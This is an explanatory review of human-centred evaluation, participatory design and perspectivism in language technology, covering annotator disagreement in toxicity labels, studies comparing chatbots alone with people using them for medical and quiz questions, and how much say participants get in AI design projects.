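# Human-centred evaluation, participatory design and perspectivism in language technology: methods, evidence and limits

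## What the three approaches are and what they object to

Human-centred evaluation, participatory design and perspectivism are three approaches to building and judging language technology (software that processes or produces human language). Human-centred evaluation measures how well a system serves the people who use it or are affected by it. Participatory design lets those people help decide what the system should be. Perspectivism is the view that differing human judgements of the same item can all be valid, and that data, models and evaluation should therefore keep them. The approaches come from different fields, but all three object to judging a system by how often its answers match a single answer fixed in advance.

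### How ten judgements become one label

Suppose a company pays ten people, called annotators or raters, to read a comment under a news article and say whether it is toxic. Six say yes and four say no. Their answers are used both to train a machine-learning system and as the answer key for testing it. The key normally holds one answer per item, so someone has to merge the ten, usually by majority vote. The company therefore stores the comment as "toxic", and that stored answer is called the gold label.

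The comment is invented, but real comments have been labelled this way. When the comment-hosting platform Civil Comments closed in 2017, it made nearly two million comments public, and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had crowdworkers rate them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation, and call the task inherently subjective. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the dataset records the share of raters who chose the label for each comment, so our comment would have a value of 0.6. A public competition then simplified the target by counting comments with a value of 0.5 or more as toxic and all others as non-toxic, according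 to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*.

Reducing ten answers to a share such as 0.6 loses the record of who gave which answer. This matters when the disagreement is between groups. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago in which student annotators saw less aggression than community members did. The share also does not show how many people voted. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* put the usual number of raters at three to ten per comment. With three raters, a single vote moves the value from 0 to 0.33, as an example in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) shows.

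The cutoff at 0.5 then discards how many annotators disagreed with the majority. A comment that all ten annotators found toxic gets the same label as one that only six did. Comments at 0.6 and 0.4 get opposite labels, although they differ by only two annotators' answers.

Finally, the label goes into a static benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that researchers run on a model and score automatically, with no user involved. A model that answers "not toxic" gets no credit, although four readers in ten would give the same answer. On a benchmark made up entirely of comments like this one, a model that always answered "toxic" would score 100 per cent, but its answer would differ from a randomly chosen annotator's four times in ten.

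The gap also appears in real data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) report that a toxicity classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the calculation properly accounted for annotators outside the majority. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The classifier was unchanged, but the task now looked fairly hard rather than nearly solved. Split votes are also common. In the research for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85 per cent of comments.

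The test does not measure whether the people under attack stay once a website installs the filter, whose harmless posts disappear, or how much work moderators have left. Nobody asked any of these people whether "would this make someone leave?" was the right question.

Gold labels are still suitable for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, as Plank (2022) accepts in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue against gold labels in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, but concede that they make testing fast and cheap. Some researchers would keep gold labels but test only on items that annotators agree about. Basile and colleagues reply that this raises the scores and hides the nature of the task. Their reply seems right for toxicity, since moderators most need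 help with the contested comments.

### Human-centred evaluation and participatory design

The three approaches object to different parts of this chain. Human-centred evaluation is concerned with what to measure, participatory design with who decides, and perspectivism with what to do when annotators split six to four. A team can adopt any one of them alone, though they are easy to confuse because the same researchers often favour all three. A company can study its users carefully without giving them a say in any decision. A dataset can preserve all ten votes even if no annotator helped choose the categories. A community can design its own test and then settle every item by majority vote.

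Human-centred evaluation comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. One of its founding ideas is Donald Norman's 1988 distinction between the gulf of execution, where people cannot work out how to make a system do what they want, and the gulf of evaluation, where they cannot interpret what it has done. Neither problem can be found by examining the system alone, so researchers watch people use it, interview them and run experiments, in the laboratory or the workplace. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to language models in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, and they consider other people affected by the models as well as users. For example, when a doctor dictates notes to a model, its errors can affect the patient, who never uses it.

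One of their cases shows how the choice of measure changes. The designers of GPTCoach, a chatbot that coaches people to exercise, first interviewed health experts and likely users. The experts said that a good coach holds back unsolicited advice and helps clients find their own goals, a counselling style known as motivational interviewing. So the team hired trained experts to code the chatbot's conversations for that style. Its conversational strategies were consistent with the style or neutral over 93 per cent of the time, though the coders' comments also identified gaps between it and skilled human coaches. The team could instead have tested whether the chatbot's advice was accurate and personalised, but that would have rewarded the unsolicited advice that the health experts warned against.

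Participatory design is older than any of this and began as labour politics. In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions worried that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled, so they started projects with sympathetic researchers. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union was among the earliest to do so. In the 1980s, the Utopia project developed methods built on hands-on experience, and the Florence project worked with nurses on hospital computing. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace two commitments back to these projects. The first is democracy, meaning that workers have a right to shape the tools that change their work. The second is mutual learning, in which designers learn how the work is done while workers learn what the technology could do. A questionnaire falls short of participatory design because it lacks this mutual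 learning, which designers need in order to know what to ask and workers need in order to know what they could ask for.

The Scandinavian researchers also held that managers and workers wanted different things and that better communication would not resolve every dispute. A design process had to deal with that conflict rather than pretend to remove it. Participatory design has since spread far beyond unions and taken looser forms, some of which leave participants very little power. Elmqvist and colleagues themselves doubt that a community process can shape the training of the largest general-purpose models, because that training costs too much, and they concentrate on systems that others build on top of those models.

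### Perspectivism

Researchers in language technology knew early on that annotators disagree, but most attributed this to vague instructions or careless work. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued that the disagreement was data. They had asked crowdworkers to read sentences from medical texts and identify the relation each expressed between two marked terms. One sentence reports that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, a group of drugs, show signs of a tissue disease. Some annotators chose "side effect", others "cause". Both readings fit the sentence, and most experts could not tell which one it expressed.

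Their alternative to the gold label is a row of counts for each sentence, with a column for every relation and two more for "none" and "other". For one sentence, all thirteen selections were "symptom". For the next, four were "other", three "none", two each "cause" and "symptom", and one "associated with". A dataset that keeps only the most popular answer labels the second sentence "other", based on a third of the selections, and gives that label the same standing as the unanimous one. With the counts, readers can see that the second sentence is vague or that the categories suit it badly.

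Aroyo and Welty listed seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that every item has one true reading, that more detailed guidelines help and that experts label better. In their experience, stricter guidelines removed disagreement by forcing people into choices they did not believe in, and quality did not change. Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30 per cent of the sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched the experts' answer on 95 per cent of those. These results are good evidence about how people read sentences, but they cannot support the article's much broader claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. For example, disagreement over what a sentence about gadolinium and a disease expresses is not evidence about whether gadolinium causes that disease.

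In 2021, *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* traced differing labels to three sources: the annotator's outlook, the ambiguity of the item, and the moment of judging, since the same person may answer differently on another day. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, then named the argument "data perspectivism" and proposed it as a general stance, for medicine as well as language. They distinguished weak perspectivism, which collects many labels for an item and then reduces them to one, from strong perspectivism, which keeps them all through training and testing. Later work usually credits this distinction to the 2023 version by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile.

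By this definition, the company with the ten annotators is already a weak perspectivist, because it asked ten people instead of one before merging their answers. A strong perspectivist would keep the ten answers, or at least the share of annotators who chose each option (the soft label), and would test how well a model reproduces them.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines weak perspectivism as the belief that a correct answer exists and some annotators come closer to it, and strong perspectivism as the belief that several answers are valid. These definitions depend on what a team believes, whereas the 2021 definition depends on what it does with its labels, and the two need not match. An engineer who thinks one answer is right may still keep every vote purely because it makes the model more accurate. A moderator may think both sides have a point about a comment but still merge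 the votes, because the comment must either stay up or come down. The 2021 definition is more useful for describing an evaluation, since anyone can check from the data whether the votes are still there.

Many researchers now use Plank's term "human label variation" for differences that reflect several plausible readings. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that at least one side must be wrong, and she separates variation from errors such as slips of attention, though the two are hard to tell apart in practice. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of variation. The first arises when the input lacks information. For example, a comment containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed reads differently depending on who wrote it, and more context would settle how to read it. The second arises when the input is clear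 but still divides people. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is plain, but people disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target, and more context would not resolve that.

The stance has many advocates but has changed ordinary practice less than one might expect. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and found that treating disagreement as noise is still the norm. They also note that recorded votes may understate disagreement, because annotators on crowdwork platforms report that they can lose their pay for departing from what the client seems to want. Some of the six who called our comment toxic may have been guessing what the other nine would say.

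### Better systems, or a right to a say

Supporters defend all three approaches on two grounds, often together. The instrumental ground is that the approach produces better systems. The normative ground is that people have a right to a say in what affects them, or that their judgement deserves to count, whether or not the system improves. Supporters of the Scandinavian projects used both arguments. Workers had a democratic right to shape their tools, and those who had done so resisted the tools less when they arrived. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn* likewise promises more accurate models and a voice for people who hold minority views.

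One can test the instrumental reason by training one model on all ten votes and another on the majority label, then comparing them. But the result can depend on how the models are scored. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, trained models to spot tweets that argue for something while leaving a premise or conclusion unstated. Five annotators had judged each of the 1,482 tweets. Scored against the majority label, every fine-tuned model did about equally well, at roughly 0.67 out of 1, whether it had learned from majority labels or from vote shares. A model built to predict the full spread of votes did better than the rest when scored against that spread. So whether keeping the votes helped depends on whether one thinks the spread is worth predicting. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024),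 in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that most perspectivist papers still score their models against merged labels, a test that could not show much of the promised benefit even if it were real.

The normative reason cannot be tested in the same way. Gordon and colleagues make this distinction unusually clear. Their system lets a website's operators choose whose judgements a toxicity filter should follow, and they report as a finding that it predicted individual annotators' judgements with an average error of 0.62, against 1.05 for a standard model. But they argue on grounds of fairness that women and Black people should weigh heavily in decisions about harassment, because they are so often its targets. The size of the error does not affect whether that argument is sound. Facts can still inform the argument by showing who is harmed when a filter fails and whether people who were promised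 influence actually had any.

The two reasons also lead to different decisions when money runs short. Many annotators cost more than a few, and a team that keeps their votes only for the sake of accuracy can drop the practice once the gain disappears, whereas a team that asked people because they were entitled to be heard cannot drop it for that reason. Fleisig and colleagues raise a different concern for the second team, which is that collecting ever more judgements from minority groups gives those groups more work and may not bring them better service.

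## Choosing what to measure: the model alone or people using it

Suppose a health service is considering a chatbot that answers the public's questions about symptoms. It could test the chatbot on written cases and count the correct diagnoses. It could give the same cases to volunteers, let them consult the chatbot, and count how often they reach the right conclusion. It could ask users to rate the answers, or observe patients in a clinic using the chatbot for real complaints. It could also follow users for months to see whether they start putting off visits to the doctor.

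These measures can give different results, and which one matters depends on what the health service wants to claim. Social scientists treat this as a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Language Technologies* (Blodgett, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers to separate the construct, which is the quality they care about and often cannot observe directly, from the procedure that turns it into a number. Here the construct might be "helps people decide whether to seek care", and the procedure might be counting correct diagnoses of written cases. Because that procedure involves no users, it would be valid only if users gave the chatbot all the facts in the case, understood the reply and acted on it.

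### What each measure can show

Model accuracy measures how well a model answers complete, well-phrased questions. Even when a model is tested alone, the choice of what to count matters. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models sort reports of patient safety events. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both did well on verdict accuracy, but GPT-5 scored 7.8 on escalating ambiguous cases and GPT-5.5 scored 66.5. A hospital that looked only at verdict accuracy would have thought the two models nearly equal.

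Comparing the accuracy of people who use the model with that of a group who do the same task without it shows whether the model helps people reach better answers. The researchers need to know the right answers, so participants usually work on somebody else's problem.

User ratings are cheap to collect and show what people like, so public leaderboards use them to rank models. But they are a poor guide to correctness in situations where people need help, because someone who cannot tell good advice from bad has no reason to rate the bad advice lower.

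Studies of ordinary use have real stakes but often lack a comparison group. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is reassuring about immediate danger, but without a comparison group the study cannot show whether the patients did better than they would have with a nurse or a paper form.

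Effects over time are the hardest to measure, partly because participants drop out. *More than Decision Support* (2026) was a four-week diary study of patients in China who used language models while seeking care. Of the 42 people recruited, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten more whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. The remaining 25 had an average age of 25, and 21 were women. People who keep a good diary for a month may also use chatbots more carefully than most.

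Short studies have the opposite problem, because they observe people before they have learned what a system can do. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested a personalised research assistant, and one participant avoided its complex actions until they felt that it "understood the basics". In a single session, this would have looked like lack of interest.

### A trial of chatbots for medical decisions

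In 2025, Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford posted a study comparing models working alone with people using them, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people online, in a sample meant to represent the UK adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them: a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, and a new mother who feels constantly out of breath and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, such as see a GP or go to an emergency department.

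The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its usual resources, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), the models alone identified the condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose a correct course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. Neither result was better than the control group's. People with a model were worse than the controls at identifying conditions, according to a revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

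The team read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in reply. Bean and colleagues list three difficulties: users did not know which facts the model needed, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. More medical knowledge would do little about the first difficulty, because a model that already names the right condition 95 per cent of the time still cannot use a symptom that nobody has mentioned.

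People using a model were less accurate at naming the condition than the model alone, by at least 60 percentage points. For choosing what to do, the gap was only about 12 points, mostly because the models alone were right little more than half the time. The health service in our example should care more about what people do, since someone with a dangerous headache needs to reach a hospital whether or not they can name the cause. The diagnosis figures make the models look better at choosing what to do than they were, and make the loss of accuracy when people used them look larger.

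The participants were also not ill. A person in pain might describe the symptoms more fully than someone working from a written scenario, or might be too unwell to type much. The three models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date as a description of what chatbots can do.

### Do newer models close the gap?

One way to close the gap is for the model to ask the questions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this at Google with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. The basic version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let users lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, some using standard questions from medical training and some using questions the model chose itself. A diagnosis counted as correct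 if it was among the model's top five. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28 per cent more accurate than the basic one. Whether doctors or the model had chosen the questions made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that missing information was a large part of the problem, and that developers can do something about it. It does not show that users made better decisions, because the researchers scored the model's list of diagnoses and not what people did after reading it. The correct answers also came from the 1,228 participants, fewer than one in ten, who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. On 517 of these cases, the model's lists were more accurate than clinicians' lists, but the clinicians could only read the finished conversation and could not ask questions themselves.

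Models may not conduct such an interview unless told to. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent four scripted complaints to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Each opened with a vague message, such as "chest hurt". In nine of the twelve conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In one script, the patient reported throwing up and suspected food poisoning, but was a diabetic who had skipped insulin, which can be an emergency. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

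The researchers then added an instruction to ask the most urgent questions first. None of the twelve conversations then included early home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The test used four invented patients, each run once with each model, so it shows that the failure still occurs but not how often.

Results may also depend on who the user is. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students in which 77.5 per cent of those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first, against 32.4 per cent of those without. In one case, of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero. Trained people may get more out of a model because they know which facts count, but expertise is not a full explanation. In a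 2024 trial with 50 physicians, which *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also summarises, access to a model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. None of these later studies repeats the Oxford comparison. The most useful next study would repeat the Oxford trial with current models that interview the user.

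### ChatBench: one set of questions, with and without users

Medical scenarios are an unusual task, and the same thing may not happen with ordinary test questions. In 2022, Mina Lee and colleagues proposed HALIE, a framework for evaluating people and language models together on five types of task, including answering questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. But they used only 30 questions, and the models of that time were far weaker.

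In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) repeated the exercise with 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. For the main study they recruited 650 online workers and paid them $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The workers had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it however they liked. Half of them tried each question on their own before using the chatbot.

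The researchers also tested both models alone. In the usual format, where a model must reply with a single letter, its accuracy differed from that of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the model reply freely and then extracted its answer, the difference fell to 10 points. Much of the gap between static benchmarks and real use may therefore come from an artificial answer format, which is easy to fix.

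The remaining 10 points still affect practical decisions. With free replies, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the difference shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. A company choosing between an expensive model and one small enough to run on a phone might reasonably decide differently after seeing the results for people using the models.

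The difference narrowed partly because people sometimes caught a model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them. People also left out information that the test would have included. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always answered correctly alone. The model had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of those conversations. More often, the person had asked something related but different, for example by omitting a number from a maths problem. Only about a third of all conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the person entering the question almost word for word, getting an answer and submitting it.

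Overall, the chatbots helped. When people had first answered alone, the chatbot led them to correct 54 per cent of their wrong answers and to change only 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. This is a much better result than in the medical trial, perhaps because the tasks differed. ChatBench participants saw a complete question with the possible answers below it, whereas participants in the medical trial had to work out which details of a story mattered and then come up with the conditions themselves. If that explanation is right, leaving users out of a test will distort the results most for problems that people cannot easily put into words.

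### The product people use and the model researchers test

In both the medical trial and ChatBench, the researchers assigned people a model instead of studying them in their own chatbot accounts. In those accounts, commercial chatbots may remember earlier conversations and adapt their answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo argue in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) that tests on a model with no memory of its user therefore miss part of its behaviour. They asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the replies. They also sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through an API, which programmers use to access a model directly. When a prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93 per cent of the API replies but 35 per cent of those from users' accounts.

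Recommendations can reasonably vary between users, because people have different tastes. But replies also varied more in users' accounts when the question had one right answer. The evidence for this is thin, because the survey included only four benchmark questions, and the researchers had picked ones that the models already answered inconsistently. They also ran 514 MMLU questions with simulated users, adding an invented profile or part of someone's chat history to the prompt. Scores varied by about 3.7 points, which was the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

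The comparison with real accounts also changed two things at once, because people had their own history and used the chat website, where companies add hidden instructions and settings. To remove the effect of history, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, opened new accounts and switched off memory. They sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the website and the API between March and May 2026. Accuracy was still 3.4 points lower on the websites, averaged over seven systems and nine benchmarks. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

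So some of what looked like personalisation in 2025 may have been an effect of the website. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model answers on each channel, so the researchers could not say what causes the difference. Adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to the API prompts did not reliably close the gap. Evaluations should therefore test the product that people will use, with the settings they will have.

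### The case for static benchmarks

Static benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they test every model on the same questions. ChatBench illustrates the difference in cost. It collected 50 answers per question from each model working alone, but only about nine conversations with people per question and model, even counting its pilot studies. Basic pay for the main study alone came to $3,250.

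Testing the model alone is also faster. By the time the Oxford trial appeared in a journal, newer models had superseded all three that it tested. A developer cannot recruit 1,300 people overnight to check whether a change made a model worse. Repeating a fixed test also makes it easier to identify why results changed, because a new study with people has different participants as well as a different model.

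Static tests can also understate a model's ability, so a low score, like a high one, may reflect the form of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared two ways of asking five recent models how urgently a patient needs care. When the prompt forced the models to choose one letter, even if they would normally have asked a question first, they were right 63.6 per cent of the time. With more natural prompts, they were right 70.1 per cent of the time.

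Some researchers propose an intermediate step in which a language model plays the user, much as LLM judges replace human raters. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient for up to 20 turns, on 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 29 correctly on average, 13 more than the models. The model that used the fewest turns stopped after five and was right a quarter of the time. A test that puts all the facts in the prompt could not reveal this failure. *MedRoundsQA* proposes using such tests to screen models before costly studies with people.

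The weak point is the simulated user. Chang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o, but it made too few mistakes and so greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations helped. When GPT-4o was the model being tested, the trained simulator's results on new questions had a correlation of 0.63 with those of real users (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.49 for testing the model alone with free replies. For Llama, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.61 to 0.65. A team would have to decide whether the improvement justifies collecting thousands of conversations to train the simulator.

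### Problems with human studies

Studies with people have their own validity problems, and other researchers often cannot check them. The ReproHum project investigates whether human evaluations in language technology are reproducible. A 2023 paper from the project, by Anya Belz and colleagues, lists the main obstacles in its title: missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws. *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces* (Calò, Penkert and Mahamood, 2025) cites estimates from this line of work suggesting that only 5 to 20 per cent of papers are repeatable without significant barriers, even with help from the original authors. The other results may be correct, but researchers cannot easily check them.

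The interface people use to give their answers can also affect those answers. In an earlier experiment that Calò and colleagues describe, participants marked the words that supported a judgement. Those who could drag the cursor across several words marked significantly more words than those who could not. Someone comparing the two groups might have mistaken this effect of the interface for a difference in reasoning.

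To see how common such problems are, Calò and colleagues asked three professional designers to assess four rating interfaces from papers in the ReproHum project against seven standard principles. The average scores ranged from 0.29 to 1.19 on a scale from 0 (not met) to 2 (met). The designers found questions with default answers, instructions that raters could not return to, and required fields that were not marked as required. Default answers are especially risky because a rater who skips the question still appears to have answered it.

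This was a small study, and the designers agreed only weakly with one another. Some of their complaints were about a submit button that was missing because of how the researchers displayed the old interfaces. No one tested whether better screens would have changed the original ratings. But most of the faults are easy to fix, so a team has little reason to wait for that evidence before trying its own screens on a few people.

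### Spencer's objection

In *Human-Centric NLP or AI-Centric Illusion?*, Spencer (2024) argues that much "human-centric" research uses people mainly as a means of improving models and reduces them to one more benchmark. One of his examples is CheckList, a 2020 method for testing models on specific language skills. Its user studies measured how many tests users created and how many bugs they found, not whether the technology served anyone better. Another example is a system that used recordings of people's eye movements to improve image captions. Spencer notes that the paper did not discuss any practical use for it. He wants researchers to involve users from the moment they define the problem.

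Three examples cannot show how common the fault is, and some of his complaints are that a paper on one subject did not cover another. But the objection does apply to part of ChatBench, where nobody had come with a question of their own and one aim was a simulator that would reduce the need for people. It applies much less to the medical trial, which also reduced people to percentages, because those percentages measured how often people would have ended up in the right place for care. A score seems compatible with taking people seriously as long as it measures something that matters to them.

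Ziems and colleagues largely agree with Spencer, writing that language model development rarely centres people. They also mention the workers who label data and review disturbing material so that a model is safe to release, a group that all five measures leave out. A chatbot could do well with every user and still depend on work that harms these workers. It also matters who chooses the questions. A static benchmark can take account of this, and researchers attempted to do so with Samiksha, a health benchmark they built with a community.

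### A procedure for choosing a measure

The health service with the chatbot could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the decision that the result will inform and the claim that it depends on. "The chatbot knows medicine" calls for a test of the model alone. "People choose the right kind of care more often with the chatbot than without it" calls for people.
2. List everyone whose outcome counts, including those who will never use the system, such as the staff of an emergency department that gets more visits. Ask some of them what a good result would be before fixing the measure.
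3. Trace the steps from the model's knowledge to that outcome. Here the user has to mention the right facts or the model has to ask for them, and then the user has to understand the advice and follow it. Place the measurement after the step that seems most likely to fail.
4. Use static tests to rule out weak models and to check later updates. Let the models answer freely, and run at least some of the tests through the product itself.
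5. Try the conversation with simulated users, then with a handful of real ones, and compare the two. If the simulated users succeed where real people fail, do not use them to predict the final result.
6. Run the main study against whatever people do now, which for symptoms usually means a search engine or their own judgement. Choose the main outcome and the number of participants in advance, and publish the instructions and screens so that others can repeat the study.
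7. If the worry is about something slow, such as people delaying care or losing confidence in their own judgement, release the system to a limited group first and keep measuring. Decide beforehand what result would lead to its withdrawal.

A team can stop after the fourth step if nobody has to interpret the output, or if earlier studies have shown that the static score predicts how well people will do when they use that kind of system. The Oxford trial is a strong reason not to stop there when a system gives medical advice to the public.

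## Deciding how much say participants have

A team that tests its system with people has to decide how much those people can change. Suppose a news website wants a filter for hateful comments. It could ask readers to rate the wording of the notice that appears when the filter removes a comment, or it could let the groups who receive most of the abuse decide whether to have a filter. The website could call either process participatory, so researchers have developed scales to distinguish levels of participation.

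### Arnstein's ladder

Many of these scales draw on one from American city planning. In the 1960s, federal programmes against poverty and urban decay promised residents a part in planning. Sherry Arnstein had advised the government on one of these programmes. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result.

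The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she did not count as participation. Officials put residents on committees with no real function, or treat their complaints as personal failings. In one case, a hospital sent a sick baby home and the baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care sessions instead of investigating the hospital. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because residents can hear, speak and sometimes advise, but officials still decide. Residents hold real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

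Surveys and interviews belong on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. She called consultation a sham when officials offer nothing else, because they can ignore the answers. She also thought it produced poor information. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing what else they could have. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. Similarly, readers asked to choose between two removal notices can't say that they would rather have more moderators.

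Consultation does not guarantee residents any influence, but one of Arnstein's own examples shows that it can change a decision. Planners in Denver thought that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Arnstein also admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since residents do not all want the same thing, and neither do officials. She said a realistic version might need 150 rungs.

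### Four questions and four modes

A single ladder poorly describes a project that gives people a lot of say over one matter and none over another. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) therefore ask four questions about each project: why it needs participation, what is open to discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes. They place each answer in one of four modes: consult, include, collaborate or own. For the website's filter, the modes might look like this.

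| | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | To make the filter less annoying | To bring it closer to people's views of what is hateful | To work out together what it should do | To let the people under attack set its purpose |
| What is on the table? | The removal notice | The training comments and their labels | The categories of abuse and the threshold for removal | Whether to build a filter at all |
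| Who? | Readers recruited for a survey | Campaigners and moderators the website picks for their expertise | Representatives chosen by the groups under attack | Representatives chosen by those groups, who lead throughout |
| What form? | A questionnaire or interview | Group discussions with the developers | Repeated sessions to build and test prototypes | Whatever process the representatives choose |

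The website's answers can fall in different columns. For example, it might decide by itself to have a filter, then let representatives set the threshold for removal. Delgado and colleagues do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project. They ask teams to state how much say participants will have on each point, which seems more useful than a general promise to involve people. A website may have good reasons to keep some decisions for itself, since it has to answer for what it publishes.

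### How much say participants get in practice

Delgado and colleagues used these questions to code 80 research papers on participatory AI projects. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80 projects, but they could influence the model itself, such as its features or decision threshold, in only eight. Eight projects involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects involved community members throughout. Most projects (68) used methods such as surveys, interviews and role play to find out what people preferred or valued, and 57 of those met their participants only once.

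No project the researchers found let participants reject AI altogether. But they had searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, and a project in which the community turned one down would probably not have produced such a paper.

The team also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects, and many had wanted to give participants more say. In companies, participation had to fit targets set by senior managers. Academics needed quick publications, and their funding could run out before they had built relationships with participants. Often the decision to use AI had already been made, and only how to use it was still open.

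Many projects saved time by using proxies for the people affected. Teachers stood in for children, and technology workers spoke for their own demographic groups. In other projects, design specialists met the participants and passed on what they learned, and one technical researcher "hardly got to talk to them at all". Some teams trained a model on participants' choices and let it vote for them. In one such resource-allocation project, people's priorities changed so much during the exercise that a researcher compared modelling them to hitting a moving target. A proxy can answer the team's questions, sometimes well, but is less likely to raise a problem that nobody on the team had thought of.

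### What newer surveys have found

Later reviews define participation differently, so they cannot show whether AI projects in general now give people more say. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) covers only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, which leaves out many of the projects where participation is weakest. *Incentives Of EdTech* (2026), a review of language technology for education, rates involvement as "middling" when people annotate or evaluate data but have no input on the research design. Much of that work would rank at or near the bottom of the 2023 scale.

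The available results are not encouraging. *The Right to AI* (2025) discusses nine participatory projects and notes that many such efforts prioritise sharing knowledge over sharing power. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of recruitment, 24 projects involved people who would use a system to make decisions, but only 14 involved people those decisions would affect.

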